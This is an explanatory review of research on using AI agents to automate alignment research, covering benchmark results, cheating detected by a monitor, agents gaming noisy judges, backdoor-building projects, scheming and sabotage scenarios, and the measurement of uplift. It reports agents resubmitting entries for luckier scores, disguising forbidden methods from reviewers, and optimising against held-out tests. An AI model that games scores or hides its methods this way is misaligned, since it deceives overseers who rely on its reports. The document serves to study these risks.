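On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

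share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 80% of one gap and 20% of the other would score 40%, the square root of 0.8 × 0.2. A method that made no progress on one of them would score zero.

| Failure | Benchmarks the agents optimised | Held-out benchmark | Gap closed on optimised benchmarks |
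| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench | 26% |
| Concealing uncertainty | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, AbstentionBench, a test of stated confidence | Science questions from SciQ | 39% |
| Hallucination (claims that a given source doesn't support) | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits | 40% |
| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI, InstrumentalEval | Unseen MACHIAVELLI games | 41% |
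| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | PrivaCI-Bench questions on EU data law | 57% |
| Social bias | Reference letters, professional biographies, racial stereotypes | Stories about two people | 60% |
| Jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) | HarmBench, JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT | 67% |
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in data) | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust | InjecAgent | 79% |
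| Deception | MASK | DeceptionBench | 82% |
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | Tests with a visible reward or a rubric open to tampering | MACHIAVELLI choices between reward and ethics | 96% |

These percentages are probably somewhat too high, because each is the best of many attempts, typically about 150. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points above the true value.

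### What the held-out tests confirmed

The top method did better than the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks, which the agents never saw. The improvements also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. For each failure, the researchers tested the larger models with whichever of the leading methods had done best on the held-out benchmark.

The most independent check was Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents difficult situations for another and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. Nobody had used Petri scores to choose these methods, and they beat the untrained models on almost every failure. But the size of the improvement could differ greatly from the benchmark result. On prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, closing about 86% of the gap to 1. On deception, it fell from 7.5 to 5.7, closing only about 28%, although the same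 method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks.

For these two failures, the researchers also audited lower-ranked methods. A method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well as the winner on deception and nearly as well on prompt injection. Much of the later improvement on the leaderboard may therefore have added little beyond higher benchmark scores, though Chen and colleagues consider four methods per failure too few to be sure.

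Optimising for several benchmarks at once seems to matter a lot. When agents optimised for a single prompt injection benchmark, they closed 71% of the gap on it. On two benchmarks they hadn't seen, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 12% on the other. The 71% result alone would have made the problem look mostly solved.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the fixes improved the target benchmarks without degrading capabilities, but its check for degradation could miss a drop of less than about 11 points. The check covered general knowledge, school mathematics and following precise instructions, with 200 to 300 questions per test, and it rejected a method only if the drop was too big to be chance.

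Scores for following instructions fell for all ten of the chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The ten results aren't fully independent, because they share the same questions and involve only five different models, but the methods probably did make the models worse at following instructions. The paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), makes more cautious claims, dropping "Reliably" from the title and describing general ability as "largely" preserved.

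A model can also look safer just by refusing more requests. In a separate week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. The highest-scoring attempt got 48, but the researchers rejected it because their checks showed that the model had become too reluctant to answer harmless questions. The best attempt that passed got 22. The researchers had anticipated this problem, but their checks would not have caught a side effect that nobody had thought to measure.

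### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours per idea. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people had worked on.

But the human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents tried about 150 methods and learned from each score. Under a geometric mean, an idea that helps on two benchmarks but fails on a third scores zero overall. An agent could see this and fix its method, but the researchers couldn't. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability.

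In its summary, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for people. The 20% is the average of six human ideas, whereas the 85% averages the best method from each of several runs. When Anthropic compares the best human method with the best agent method, the agents' method is only 20% ahead. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

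The agents are cheap enough to be an attractive option. Five agents running for 48 hours cost at most $960 in model fees, at about $4 an hour each, while one person working for eight hours costs $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour. These figures exclude the computing power for training and the time people spent choosing and checking the benchmarks.

Thirty runs in which agents started from a human idea ended with about the same scores as thirty runs without one. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That seems plausible for searching among training methods, but people had already decided which failures to work on, how to measure them and which side effects to forbid.

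### Cheating and the trial on a Claude model

After the runs, an AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of them, agents re-ran an existing method to get a luckier score, and in a few they tried to disguise a forbidden approach from the reviewer. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three among attempts on the same failure, and none was a method the study reported. If the monitor caught nearly everything, cheating barely affected the results. But the monitor relied partly on agents writing down what they were doing, and Anthropic warns that future models may not do so.

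The most ambitious trial used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, the best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit using about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls the method roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production training. But the agent was now optimising its Petri score, so the audit was no longer an independent test. The audit also covered only the ten failures, while production training has to address many others.

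The held-out tests support the claim that agents can find training methods that reduce a known, measurable failure in small models. Readers still have to judge whether the benchmarks capture what they mean by deception or power seeking, and whether the improvement would last, since Chen and colleagues didn't test whether it survives further training on other tasks. The Petri ratings also depend on AI judgement, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran the audits of the small models and rated them.

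### Arcadia Impact's three case studies

Agents' scores can rise even when much of their work is wasted or misdirected. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, Arcadia Impact's team describes three projects in which four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard, usually for about 16 hours. Each run produced a couple of hundred submissions full of jargon, and researchers who read them often got the wrong impression.

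To see what the agents were doing, the team copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and asked the copy about its goal. A judge model then rated how well that goal, and the agent's behaviour, matched what the researchers wanted. The team acknowledges that an agent could lie in these check-ins. One reader of the post objected that asking an agent whether it would behave differently without competition might change the answer.

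In the first project, agents had to teach a model sets of linked concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the missing ones. The score on held-out data rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the check-ins showed that one agent had dropped its own work to copy a competitor, another was optimising directly against the held-out score, and a third had submitted more than ten near-identical entries, hoping one would score higher by chance. The team thinks this did little harm to the overall run. A held-out test can confirm that the model learned the concepts, as long as agents can't keep resubmitting to it.

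The second project was to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) that would survive further training. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. They then built harder tests and used them to develop a method that survived random fine-tuning. A rerun went much the same way. The team considers this by far its most successful project, and suspects that the agents did better work because they could no longer raise their score.

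The idea is interesting, but two runs of one task are weak evidence for it. The result is also harder to verify because the official score could no longer separate good methods from mediocre ones, so the team had to judge whether the agents' own tests were sensible. The agents' descriptions of their work had also become almost impossible to follow.

The third project was the closest to conceptual research. Agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading through the AI safety community, and an AI judge scored the drafts. The post had barely changed after about 150 submissions. The agents had worked out that the judge's scores were noisy, so they kept resubmitting the same text until it got a high score. When the team asked them to do proper research instead, they still prioritized the score.

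A rerun with a different Claude model and more time failed in the same way. The researcher dismissed it entirely, but the check-ins showed some useful work. After a restart, one agent stopped optimising for the score and analysed posts from a research forum, though it went back to the score as soon as it lost first place. The researcher had judged the first project too favourably and this one too harshly.

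There was no held-out test for the blog post, so judgments of its quality depend on the reader. The team admits that the task may also have encouraged bad behaviour by fixing the conclusion in advance. And three projects chosen as illustrations can't show how often such failures happen. But the same thing happened when a reader asked Claude Fable to write an image-processing program. The reader told it that a hidden test set was the real goal, but Claude Fable's last 13 submissions were still variations on one method with different random starting points.

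### Problems that come with a score

All of these projects, even the blog post, gave agents a number to improve. For many alignment problems, finding a good number takes most of the effort. Chen and colleagues note that a new or very rare failure may have no benchmark, which leaves agents nothing to optimise. Other failures might appear only after an AI has worked for days. Each attempt would then take far longer than the 30 minutes of training in their study, so agents could not try hundreds of methods as quickly.

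Wen and colleagues expect the main constraint on alignment research to shift from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. This limits how much agents like these can help. If a researcher needs three weeks to design a good test and one week to find a method that does well on it, agents that found the method instantly would make the work only 1.33 times as fast. They might also find a better method than the researcher would have. But if the test is poor, they may reach a high score sooner without solving the problem.

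## What does this mean for plans to automate alignment research?

So far, people have chosen the alignment problems that agents work on and designed the scores that agents try to raise. Under plans to automate alignment research, AI would gradually take over both tasks. In 2023, a team at OpenAI said its goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. The idea has become more urgent now that AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope this process will lead to a breakthrough in AI safety, while many safety experts fear the process.

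### How each generation would check the next

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, describe a simplified version of the plan. It involves a series of AI agents, each more capable than the one before:

1. Researchers build Agent 0, which can write code, run experiments and design tests. They confirm that it is not scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
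2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with people to find ways of aligning Agent 1, and to gather evidence about whether Agent 1 is scheming.
3. The team combines all the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely Agent 1 is to be scheming.
4. If the risk is low enough, the company deploys Agent 1, which then helps to assess Agent 2, and so on.

At first, people set the research directions, decide what the results mean and write the assessment. Later, agents propose new lines of research and new ways to measure progress, and write more of the assessment. People then act like a funding body reviewing what its grants have produced. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI forecaster, compares them to the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and expects such a board to depend on explanations written by AI.

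The plan's main attraction is that nobody has to work out directly how to align a system far smarter than people. If each agent is only slightly more capable than its predecessor, the predecessor may be able to do the research needed to align it. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team and now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, makes this case in *Alignment is not solved*. He thinks researchers only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust to do it well. They should be able to follow its work, since it would be in their own field.

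But each step depends on the ones before. The people assessing Agent 1 also have to estimate whether its research can be judged well enough to rely on when assessing Agent 2. If that estimate is wrong, all the later assessments could be wrong too.

### Failure without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues worry that a company could become confident that a dangerous agent is safe because the alignment research contains errors that nobody has noticed, even though every agent was trying to help. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. Agents could scheme from the start and sabotage the research, or the research could fail to find a way to align the next agent, in which case the company would at least know that it had failed.

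These errors can enter when researchers use a test result to predict behaviour they can't safely observe, or combine many results into one estimate. They can also enter when someone chooses which research to pursue, since an assessment can look thorough and still omit the experiment that would have exposed the danger. People make mistakes in this work too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect the mistakes to be harder to find when AI does it.

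Training rewards AI research for looking correct to people, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss. The problem could get worse when agents start to design their own measures of success, because a hidden flaw in a measure would affect all later research that tries to improve scores on it.

Agents also make mistakes that people would not. A reviewer who has heard about the file called "scheming_test.py" can check for revealing file names. But models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so they might recognize an AI-written test as a test from its style alone, and few reviewers would think to check for that.

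AI research is also likely to be more correlated than human research, because copies of the same model share training data and tend to reason in similar ways. One reader of Leike's post argued that science is trustworthy mainly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If one model does most of a field's research, the field loses much of that protection against error. Leike suggests asking models to replicate their most interesting results many times, which would catch flukes but not a mistake that every copy makes.

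Agents can also produce far more studies than people can, which pressures reviewers to work quickly and makes it harder to see how the studies depend on one another.

Finally, aligning very capable systems may require arguments that people can't follow at all, perhaps because they use concepts that no person has. Reviewers would then be unable to find errors, however long they looked. This is mostly a concern for the later stages of the plan.

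These are good reasons for concern, but no study has compared the rates of undetected errors in human and AI alignment research. AI may also catch errors that people miss, as it did in the formal theorem statements that specialists had already reviewed. It isn't clear whether AI will be better at finding subtle errors in alignment research than at producing them.

Chen and colleagues, whose agents reduced ten known alignment failures, respond that their work avoids the problem because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". That is a good reason to trust their scores. But anyone making an overall safety assessment also has to judge how much they can infer about a more capable model from a lower score, which no benchmark can determine.

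### Ten papers with one shared assumption

Errors can also arise when researchers combine results, even if every paper is sound on its own terms. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N, each giving evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the papers all assume the same theory of why agents behave as they do, and that theory is wrong, all ten could be uninformative.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the company starts with even odds that the new agent is dangerous, and each paper doubles the odds that it is safe. If the papers are independent, ten of them raise those odds to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. The chance of danger is then 1 ÷ 1,025, or about 0.1%.

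Now suppose that, after seeing the papers, there is a 10% chance that their shared assumption is false and that they say nothing either way. In that case the company is back to even odds. With n papers and a chance q that the assumption is false,

chance of danger = (1 − q) × 1 ÷ (1 + 2ⁿ) + q × ½

With ten papers and q = 10%, this is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. That is roughly 50 times the risk the company would calculate if it treated the papers as independent, even though no individual paper contains a mistake.

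Writing more papers of the same kind would hardly help. If q stays at 10%, the chance of danger is still 5% with twenty papers or a thousand. To get that chance below 1%, the company would have to reduce q to less than 2% by testing the assumption itself or finding evidence that doesn't depend on it. This is a serious problem for automated research, because agents can produce a thousand papers of the same kind much more easily than an independent line of evidence.

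The risk also builds up over generations. If ten generations each had an independent 5% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be about 40%. At 0.1% each, it would be about 1%.

The shared assumption in this example is easy to state, so researchers could ask how likely it is to be false and adjust their estimate. Engineers already have methods for mapping how pieces of safety evidence depend on one another. An assumption that nobody has noticed is much harder to allow for. Checking the papers in pairs may not reveal it, because a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are, as Bowkis and colleagues point out.

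These links can also change suddenly. Suppose many papers rely on the assumption that a model can't manipulate its own training to protect its goals. That may be true of every model so far, but if Agent N+1 learns to do it, all of those papers become unreliable at once.

A company could try to simplify the problem by having an agent choose the few most important papers for people to read closely. But then the assessment depends on the agent's judgement about which papers matter, which is also hard to check.

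### Why trial and error may not correct the mistakes

Science has progressed despite many mistakes because later experiments exposed them. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but note that this kind of correction works better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test conclusively. They worry that in alignment, the decisive experiment may be the deployment of a dangerous system. If the safety assessment was wrong, people could find out too late to fix it.

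*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving an experimental drug to a patient shows directly whether it works, but a bad drug may kill the patient. Testing the drug in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people.

Research on AI capabilities has feedback that is both fairly direct and fairly safe. People may not be able to tell in advance whether an idea for a new training method is good, but a company can try it and see whether benchmark scores improve. Even a document about company culture might eventually have a measurable effect on profits. Griffin claims only that measuring the improvement is usually safe, not that more capable AI is safe. For alignment, the direct test would be to deploy a possibly misaligned superintelligence and see what happened.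 The safe alternative is to ask people whether the research looks good, but this rewards work that merely looks good.

There is some evidence against this pessimism. Leike reports that, in automated audits, Anthropic's models became much better aligned during 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, behaved better than the May models, and Opus 4.5, released in November, behaved better still. The team noticed that some models could tell when they were being tested. It found and removed a dataset that caused much of this in Opus 4.5, and the finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned.

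So trial and error works for some alignment problems, but these were ones people could observe and survive. Leike says alignment is still "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models produce. He considers alignment unsolved for models whose actions people can't understand.

The dispute is therefore about when this kind of feedback will run out. If most mistakes show up in weak systems first, researchers can fix them before they become dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is strongest for failures that appear only once an AI is capable enough to hide them or do irreversible harm.

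### Carlsmith's case for starting with checkable work

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he argues that people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely if they begin with the parts they can check and use those to improve how they judge the rest. Carlsmith has since joined Anthropic to work on Claude's values.

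Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate only requires checking whether a number has improved. What he calls normal science is harder, because researchers have to interpret their results, but they can test an interpretation with further experiments or mathematics. He puts much alignment research in this category, including studies of what happens inside a model when it gives a misleading explanation. The hardest kind is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. He thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging such work, and cites the lasting disagreements in philosophy.

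He expects automating experimental alignment research to be about as hard as automating biology or physics. Alignment researchers even have some advantages, because they can look inside a model, repeat an experiment thousands of times and often get results quickly. The immediate goal is an AI that does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. It would not need to be superintelligent, and people could still supervise it.

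People can judge an AI's research by looking at the work itself or at what produced it. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation. For a textbook on string theory, an output-focused check would mean reading it and working through the claims. A process-focused check would mean asking whether its authors are respected physicists and whether other experts reviewed it.

Most real judgements combine the two. Carlsmith gives the example of a police investigator who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The investigator is partly judging the story and partly judging that this suspect couldn't have invented such a good one. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

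This helps explain why an AI's paper can be harder to review than a colleague's, even if the two look equally good. A reviewer usually has reason to believe that a colleague was trying to find the truth and would have mentioned a serious doubt. That is much less certain with an AI trained to earn approval, so the reviewer has to get more assurance from the paper itself.

People can use AI to strengthen output-focused evaluation, for example by having two models debate a claim or by splitting a hard question into easier ones. These techniques are forms of scalable oversight, in which AI helps people supervise work they couldn't judge well alone. For process-focused evaluation, people can study how a model behaves across many situations or examine its internal workings for signs of its goals.

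### Would the first stage help with the second?

Carlsmith's plan depends on experimental research improving people's judgement of conceptual research. He suggests several ways it could:

- Researchers take a question with a known answer, have one AI argue for the truth and another for a falsehood, and see whether the debate leads an uninformed judge to the right side.
- They keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results.
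- They plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them.
- They train a model only on data from before a certain date and test its forecasts of what happened next.

Automated researchers could run many of these tests and invent better ones. The tests have answer keys, even though the method they evaluate is meant for questions without them.

Process-focused research could help in a similar way. Suppose people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3.

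The most damaging reply, from a reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is that success on levels 1 and 2 can't show whether a model has learned to give correct answers or answers that look correct to people. People can tell the difference on those levels, so both kinds of model would get full marks. Their answers would differ only on level 3, where nobody can check them.

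One way to tell real progress from persuasive but flawed output is to use tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, which Bowkis and colleagues recommend for research on oversight. Researchers could train a model on the approval of non-experts and then have experts grade its work. If the model had learned only to please its judges, the experts should find more errors than the non-experts did. Agents could run this test at scale. Passing it wouldn't show that a method works on tasks nobody can judge, but a method that failed even with experts available would not be ready for harder work.

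The discussion also raised the problem that people can check the claims in an AI's output but not what it leaves out. If a model's output identifies an important idea missing from a paper, the researcher can usually see whether the criticism is right. But the researcher can't confirm that nothing is missing when the output identifies no problems. Carlsmith replied that this applies equally to other kinds of research. A company that asks for better model designs can test the ones it gets, but can't be sure they are the best the AI could offer. That is a fair answer about the speed of research, where a missing idea means slower progress, but it is less reassuring for a safety assessment, where the missing idea could be the reason the system is dangerous.

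The same reader doubted that people could automate normal science without also automating conceptual thinking. Suppose one experiment finds that the brain takes about one millisecond to reabsorb a chemical, and another finds that it takes about ten. Repeating both would only confirm the difference. Someone has to suspect that one experiment isn't measuring what its authors think it is. Carlsmith agreed that normal science needs a lot of conceptual thinking, but said his categories depend on how people evaluate an idea, not on how they come up with it. Once someone has the suspicion, an experiment can probably test it.

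Carlsmith is also reassured that companies want AI to do hard-to-judge work in every field, so they should be willing to pay for better evaluation. But another reader argued that companies can often wait for results instead. Someone could give an AI $100,000 and promise to reward it if it turned the money into $1 billion, delaying the reward by a year to check for lawbreaking. They wouldn't have to understand any of the AI's decisions. If this works in most of the economy, companies may have little reason to solve the problem that alignment researchers care about most.

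Bowkis and colleagues accept that generalising from easier tasks and scalable oversight are the leading approaches, but see unsolved problems with both. A model can't learn to design a good honesty test by predicting the results of existing tests if those tests don't measure honesty. And debate usually breaks a claim into steps that together prove it, whereas a safety assessment combines uncertain pieces of evidence that may depend on one another. In the ten-paper example, a judge could check every paper perfectly and still conclude that the risk was 0.1%.

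Little evidence exists to settle the matter. Leike writes that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though much of its 2025 scalable oversight research focused on them. The team's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks it had answers for didn't benefit from reasoning. Agents nearly closed the gap on training a strong model with a weak teacher, a problem Carlsmith considers central to this stage. But the method that researchers tried on a production model gave no clear improvement.

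The first stage therefore seems more useful for rejecting bad evaluation methods than for proving that a good one will work on questions nobody can check. If debate often leads people to the wrong answer on questions with known answers, a company has a strong reason not to rely on it elsewhere, but the company learns less if debate does well on those questions. Ruling out bad methods is still valuable, and Carlsmith also hopes that automated research will produce evidence of danger, which could persuade companies to slow down.

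Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues more than their papers' titles suggest. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build a human-level alignment researcher without major conceptual advances. But he accepts that the safety case for it would be partly conceptual, since someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk. Bowkis and colleagues expect serious errors in this step. Delaying conceptual work won't remove the need for it. In a 2026 essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that AIs will face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them.

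Scheming would make all of this harder. An agent that wanted to mislead its supervisors could do honest work on the easy tasks and sabotage the hard ones, so they could learn little from its record about how it would behave later. It could also hold back good ideas. Carlsmith thinks people might still get useful experimental work from such an agent if they could check the output very thoroughly and keep the agent from causing harm in other ways. He calls the idea frightening and would prefer to find another plan.

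### The costs of being wrong about uplift

A company that overestimates how much AI agents help with its research may rely on unsound work, while one that underestimates it may do too little safety research before its next model is ready. A company can make either mistake about the same agents, because they may help a great deal with experiments and very little with conceptual work.

Suppose that a company needs 24 months of human work to make its next model safe, half of it checkable and half conceptual. The model was due in 24 months, but AI has doubled the pace of capabilities research, so it will be ready in 12. Suppose also that AI doubles the speed of the checkable work but gives no real uplift on the conceptual work. The numbers are invented, but they make the two mistakes easier to compare:

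| What the safety team does | Work really finished after 12 months | Work the team thinks it has finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does everything by hand | 50% | 50% |
| Uses AI for the checkable half only | 75% | 75% |
| Uses AI for both halves and believes it doubles the speed of both | 75% | 100% |

The team that dismisses AI finishes a third less work than it could have. The team that trusts AI everywhere finishes as much as the more careful team, but doesn't know that a quarter of the work is missing. In practice, the trusting team could be worse off, because a false conclusion can mislead other research in a way that an unanswered question doesn't.

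Which mistake is worse depends partly on what the company would do if it knew the work was incomplete. If it would delay releasing the model, the team that works by hand is safer than the overconfident one, even though it has done less. If competition means the company will release the model anyway, knowing about the gap is less useful and the amount of sound research matters more, so dismissing AI could be the worse mistake.

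If AI also doubled the speed of conceptual work, a team that used it for everything would finish on time, while a team that used it only for the checkable half would still be at 75%. Too much caution about conceptual work can therefore also delay a team. The size of that delay is hard to estimate because nobody has yet measured the uplift on conceptual alignment research.

The harm from dismissing AI entirely is easier to see. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, called the company's warning to investors about accelerating progress "highly scary". Capabilities teams will not stop using agents just because safety teams doubt the agents' work. Griffin argues that the important question is whether alignment research can keep up, since a solution is of little use if it arrives after the dangerous system.

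Alignment teams do seem to value the tools. Leike describes an informal poll from around the release of Opus 4.5, in which alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. By the same reasoning as for OpenAI's headcount question, that implies an uplift of 1.11x to 1.33x. These are only opinions, about models that are now a year old, but a team that refused to use AI then would probably have given up something worthwhile.

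Leike also says that decisions requiring research taste take up only a very small part of his team's time, so automating the engineering could make researchers far more productive. He may well be right about the time, but a few short decisions, such as one about what a test result means for a more capable model, can determine whether months of engineering are worth anything.

Believing in uplift too early can do harm even if no flawed research gets through. Carlsmith worries that the idea of leaving alignment to AI will make people complacent about how much they still have to do themselves. A company might put off hiring safety researchers because it expects agents to do the work next year. If the agents turn out to be less useful than it hoped, it will also be missing the research those people would have done.

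A safety team can avoid much of both problems by using AI's work without relying on it. It can have agents search for flaws in an argument, run more experiments or suggest explanations, and count a conclusion as evidence only after checking it in a way that doesn't depend on how convincing it sounds. A false lead then wastes some of the team's time but doesn't make a dangerous model look safe. Checking will cancel some of the speed-up, and on conceptual questions it could cancel nearly all of it.

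That leaves the company with conceptual work it can't safely rush. Carlsmith thinks slowing capabilities research would remain extremely important even if people managed to automate alignment research, because trying to do so much of it during very rapid AI progress would still be dangerous.

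## How should uplift be measured?

A safety team that wants to use AI only where it helps needs separate uplift figures for its checkable work and its conceptual work. For checkable work, researchers can choose among several designs, each with its own errors:

| Design | What it measures | Error it removes | Error it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomise each task to AI or no AI | Time saved on the tasks people submit | Guesses about how long the work would have taken | People hold back the tasks that AI helps with most |
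| Randomise people to AI or no AI | The difference between two groups | Much of the holding back of tasks | Keen AI users refuse to join, and differences in skill add noise |
| Give everyone the same task | Speed or quality on that task | Choosing convenient tasks | The task may not resemble real work |
| Estimate from work transcripts | Time saved on tasks people did with AI | Faulty memory of hours worked | The time without AI is still a guess |
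| Survey staff | Perceived gains in speed or value | Narrow coverage, since a survey can ask about any work or model | People misjudge what they would have done without AI |
| Retest people with each new model | The gain from one model to the next | Refusal to work without AI | No comparison with working unaided |

METR's trial that began in August 2025 randomised which tasks developers could use AI for. Its results were unreliable, mainly because developers chose not to take part or held tasks back. METR thinks shorter, more intensive experiments could help, possibly with higher pay. Developers would presumably accept a few days without AI more readily than several months.

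Randomising people rather than tasks makes it harder for participants to hold tasks back, because each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. But someone who dislikes doing half their work without AI will dislike doing all of it that way even more. This design also needs far more participants. Suppose about one developer in six takes at least 1.65 times as long as the typical developer. If AI had no effect, a trial with eight people in each group could easily produce an uplift anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6. Narrowing that range to about 10% either way would take more than 400 people in total.

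Giving everyone the same work removes some of the noise. For example, *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) randomised people and had them all attempt the same series of edits to a social media design. But people still differ in skill, and the edits may not resemble a designer's normal work.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists other ways a trial of AI can go wrong. People in the group without AI may use it anyway. If AI halves a ten-hour job and a fifth of that group secretly use it, the group's average falls to nine hours, and the measured uplift is 1.8 instead of 2. A company may also update its model halfway through, so researchers should use the same version throughout.

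The guidelines set a strict significance level of 0.005 for new claims about cause and effect. The slowdown in METR's 2025 trial had a p-value of about 0.03, so it would not meet this standard.

### METR's fixed-task pilot

In METR's pilot, everyone sped up the same fine-tuning script with either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI. METR reported on 30 November 2026 that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in the full eight hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up over Opus 4.6 (8 ÷ 4.4).

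Enthusiasts have little reason to stay away from such a study, though participants who get the older model may still be disappointed. If they try less hard as a result, the newer model will look better than it is.

It is also better to compare how long groups take to reach the same result than to compare their results after the same time, because a ratio of working hours is easier to interpret. If one group gets the script down to 20 minutes and another to 15, the second group isn't necessarily a third more productive, since the last five minutes may have been much harder to remove than the first five.

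But the ratio depends on which result the researchers choose. If either model can find the easy improvements in the first hour, the speed-up at that point is 1, even if Fable 5 is far ahead by the end. The 1.8 also doesn't show how long people with Opus 4.6 would need to match Fable 5's eight-hour result. They might need twelve hours, or never match it.

To turn the 1.8 into an uplift over working without AI, a company would also need to know how much Opus 4.6 helps. If Opus 4.6 has an uplift of U on this task, Fable 5 has an uplift of about 1.8 × U. That would be 5.4 if Opus 4.6 makes people three times as fast, but 1.5 if it slows them down as much as early-2025 tools slowed the developers in METR's study.

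A small group working without AI would supply the missing number but would bring back some of the refusals. Old records of people doing the same task unaided might also work, but AI can now do many of the tasks from a few years ago by itself.

Speeding up a script is a well-defined task, and may be unusually easy for AI. METR (2026) argued in July that agents could plausibly find good solutions to many "textbook" or "toy" research problems without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading companies use. It also noted that most benchmarks of AI research give no human score for comparison, or only the score humans reach after 8 or 40 hours.

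### Repeating the test with every new model

A company could run a test like METR's whenever a new model comes out, measure the speed-up over the previous model, and multiply the results. If three successive models gave speed-ups of 1.5, 1.8 and 1.4, the latest would be about 3.8 times as fast as the model before the first. Fifty one-hour tasks, with one person on each at $150 an hour, would cost $7,500 per model. Testing the previous model in the same round would double the cost. The company would need new people each time it reused a task, because anyone who had already done it would be faster the next time.

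Errors build up along the chain. If five results each had an independent error of about 20% in either direction, their product would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.5. A consistent bias is worse. AI companies train their models on work with checkable results, which is also the easiest kind to use in a test. If this made every new model look 10% better than it is on ordinary work, five rounds would inflate the total by 61%.

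The tasks also have to change as people's jobs do, or the company will be measuring how fast AI does work that people no longer do. But if it changes all the tasks at once, multiplying the results no longer means much, because each result is for a different job.

### What happened when Fable 5 disappeared

Researchers sometimes get a comparison between models without arranging one. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the ban and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

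Hua measured the share of proposed code changes that developers merged (added to a project) within seven days. That share was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. Hua also found that during model upgrades in 2026, developers who switched to the newer model merged 2.4% more changes per week than those who didn't, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more.

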